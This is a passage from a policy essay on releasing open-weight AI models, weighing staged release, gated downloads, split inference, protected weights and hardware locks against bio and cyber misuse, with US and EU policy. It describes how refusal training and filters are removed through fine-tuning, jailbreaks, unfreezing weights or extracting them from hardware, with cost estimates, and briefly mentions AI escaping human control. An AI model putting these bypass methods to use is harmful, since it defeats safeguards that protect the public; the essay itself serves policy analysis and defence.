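Testing the model without filters shows how it behaves when someone first downloads it. To learn what that person could turn it into, DeepSeek would also have to fine-tune it as an attacker would. Liu doubts whether AI companies will keep to such voluntary rules when they conflict with commercial interests.

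### Between an API and a public download

In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security companies tested the model first, then Z.AI offered it through an API and finally published the weights. Thinking Machines suggests similar stages, including fine-tuning access for vetted defenders and full access to the weights for vetted safety researchers. The developer keeps complete control until it publishes the weights, so it can watch for misuse and fix problems while defenders prepare. But monitored use may reveal little about what attackers will do once they can retrain the model. The developer also loses customers if it delays so long that a competitor publishes first.

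With a gated download, only approved people receive the weights, usually after an identity check and under a licence. The developer can't control what they do with the file, and one dishonest or careless recipient can make it public. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence forbade it. A developer could put a different hidden fingerprint in each copy to trace a leak, but Tse and colleagues note that fingerprints are hard to preserve once others can modify the weights.

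A developer can also publish most of a model and keep some of its layers on a server. The user's computer runs the early layers, sends the activations to the server, and receives the results. The developer can then refuse service to banned users and may be able to run a probe on the activations. The main difficulty is speed, because the model produces one token at a time. If each token requires a round trip of 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token reply takes 50 seconds longer. The user also needs a connection and has to send the developer activations computed from private text. Users can also see the inputs and outputs of the missing layers, so they could train replacements.

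*Gradient Immunity* (2026) proposes protecting only a small set of weights that matter for safety and leaving the rest open to fine-tuning. An attacker who can't change the protected part looks for the open weights that solve:

$$W_{\text{open}}^{1} = \arg\min_{W_{\text{open}}} L\big(M(W_{\text{open}}, W_{\text{prot}}),\, D_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

*M* is the model, *W*_open and *W*_prot are its open and protected weights, and *L* is its error on a set of harmful examples, *D*_adv. The proposal aims to ensure that no choice of open weights makes the model both harmful and useful while the protected weights stay fixed. It assumes that attackers won't delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because doing so would take far more resources than ordinary fine-tuning. That is a large assumption for a model people can download, because "freezing" weights only tells the training software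 not to update them, and the user can change that instruction. Encryption hides weights in storage, but the computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model.

A hardware lock is meant to close that gap. The developer encrypts the weights, and only a protected area inside an approved processor can decrypt and use them. In principle, the processor could run the model only with its filters, block fine-tuning, or stop working unless the developer renews a licence. This would preserve more central control than any other form of download. But every user would need suitable hardware, and attackers could examine their own processors for as long as they liked. One successful extraction would produce an unlocked copy of the weights. A strict lock would also prevent much of the research and adaptation that people want open weights for.

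### One model, three forms of release

Suppose a developer has trained a model that may help with biological weapons and is choosing between an API, an API with fine-tuning, and open weights. The table shows which safeguards the developer would keep under each option.

| Safeguard | API | API with fine-tuning | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Remains | Remains, and the provider can reject uploads that would fill the gap | Remains at first, but anyone can teach the model the missing material or put it in a prompt |
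| Refusal training | Remains, though a jailbreak may get past it | A customer may weaken it, but the provider can test the result | Anyone can remove it |
| Safety classifiers and activation probes | Check every request | Check every request, though fine-tuning may make probes less reliable | Work only if the person running the model wants them |
| Identity checks, logs and bans | Apply to all users | Apply to all users, with stricter checks for fine-tuning | Apply only on the developer's own service |
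| Correction or withdrawal | Reaches everyone | Reaches everyone | Doesn't reach existing copies |

A developer that serves a model through an API has to keep paying for its defences. The most efficient classifiers need little computation, but the developer also needs staff to review alarms and vet biologists whose legitimate work the classifiers block. If it offers fine-tuning, it must also pay to screen each dataset and test each resulting model. A developer that releases open weights pays for filtering and worst-case tests before release and has no monitoring to pay for afterwards. Other people bear most of the harm from any later misuse.

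Suppose also that the developer tests laboratory problem-solving and judges that a model scoring 60 or more would give a novice serious help. Its model scores 52 with refusals removed, and 63 after further biology training and with a web browser. The strongest open-weight model already available scores 50 as published and 60 after the same treatment.

Before offering the API, the developer should show that skilled attackers need a long time to get dangerous answers from the complete system, and that the developer can detect and fix a jailbreak quickly. Before adding fine-tuning, it should repeat those attacks on models trained with harmful data, including data disguised as harmless. It might restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers, since someone who evades the screening could push the model from 52 towards 63. If it publishes the weights, it must assume that someone will reach 63, which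 is above the developer's limit.

A developer that cares only about the increase over existing models would see a difference of three points and might publish anyway. Comparing its own modified model with the unmodified rival would misleadingly show a difference of 13 points. The developer could instead train the model again with more biology filtered out of the data, then repeat the worst-case test. Repeating the test would be essential because filtering made small models much harder to retrain but did little for gpt-oss.

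### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let people outside the large companies find out how models fail. Thinking Machines points out that researchers learned how shallow refusals are by studying open weights directly. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims and attack a model with the same tools criminals would use.

Privacy and competition are further reasons to release open weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, argued in 2024 that open weights let people use a model without sharing data with another company, and that they reduce a few large developers' control of the market. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a business running its own copy can't lose access overnight, as Fable 5's customers did. Local developers can adapt the model to languages that a large company might neglect.

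Open weights also help defenders. OpenAI built its gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers by fine-tuning gpt-oss, and the winners of a US government competition fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open weights could also reduce the longer-term danger that most worries its author, which is future AI systems that could automate all intellectual work and escape human control. Open weights could do this by speeding up safety research and making more people aware of what AI can do.

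This case is strongest for models whose dangerous abilities are modest. For more capable models, a developer could keep part of the research benefit by giving vetted researchers access to the weights. This would do less for competition, because the developer would still decide who could use the model.

### The case for holding them back

The main argument for restriction is that a mistaken release is permanent. A developer that keeps a safe model closed can publish the weights a year later, with the public losing a year of benefits, but better tests can't undo the release of a dangerous model. Some of the harms are already occurring. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Özcan and colleagues warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety, since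 open-weight models keep getting more capable.

Some people want governments to enforce restrictions. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the United States could ban models that fail a safety assessment. Most users get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on an American company's cloud, and US law can reach both. A ban would probably deter ordinary businesses. It would do less to stop determined criminals or companies abroad, and the article acknowledges that stopping them would take international cooperation, particularly with China.

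### Counting only the added risk

A third view is that a developer should be judged only on the danger its release adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one denies its benefits to everyone else and barely hinders the criminals. OpenAI gave comparison with existing models more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. Thinking Machines relied on the same comparison for Inkling.

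Models with equal scores can still differ in danger, because one that runs on cheaper hardware or is easier to fine-tune may put the same ability within reach of more people. Thinking Machines says it considered whether Inkling's ease of customisation or its ability to handle images and sound could have that effect.

Small increases can also add up. If each new open-weight model scores three points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, even though each developer considers its own increase negligible. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as the increase. DeepSeek's lowest tier has this weakness because a model qualifies by being less capable than the strongest open-weight model, and that threshold rises with every advance. A fixed upper limit would prevent this, but competitors might overtake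 a developer that observed one alone.

### When open models catch up with closed ones

The added-risk argument also applies to closed models, because a strong filter stops an attacker only if they can't get the same help elsewhere. In a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and of another House committee write that an American developer had found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.AI) could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release.

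The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), estimates that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. On that estimate, filters on a closed model mainly delay attackers until open-weight models catch up. A few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the closed model to find and patch flaws before attackers have anything similar, but preparing for a new biological threat may take far longer.

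A closed model's filters keep some value after an open-weight model matches its abilities. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware and some expertise, so a closed service may still be the easiest source of help for a novice. The filters matter less if a hosting company offers the open-weight model cheaply and without filters. Filters on the newest closed model also help prevent misuse of any abilities that no open-weight model has.

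### What European and American policy asks

In July 2025, the European Union published the final version of its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code advises developers of both open-weight and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. Because developers can hardly monitor open-weight models in use, the code encourages them to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model. This advice fits the technical limits well, although documentation mainly helps users who want to behave responsibly.

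The United States had no binding rules specific to open weights when Özcan and colleagues wrote in mid-2025. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that an executive order from June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Such a review could reveal a dangerous open-weight model in time to stop its publication. After publication, the government could not take the model offline as it did Fable 5 with export controls, because no single company could withdraw every copy.

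The House chairmen's report warns that attackers could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. That is more than the tens of dollars Casper and colleagues estimated for a long fine-tuning attack, perhaps because Zhipu's model is larger, but many criminals could still afford it. The report's 12 recommendations include systematic testing of Chinese models, a record of which AI models each product contains, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

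The chairmen also want an American open-weight initiative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill with a similar aim, which would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. These measures could reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers and the risk of hidden flaws in their products. They would do little about jailbreaks or tampering, because a criminal can ignore a procurement rule and can fine-tune the refusals out of an American model as easily as a Chinese one.
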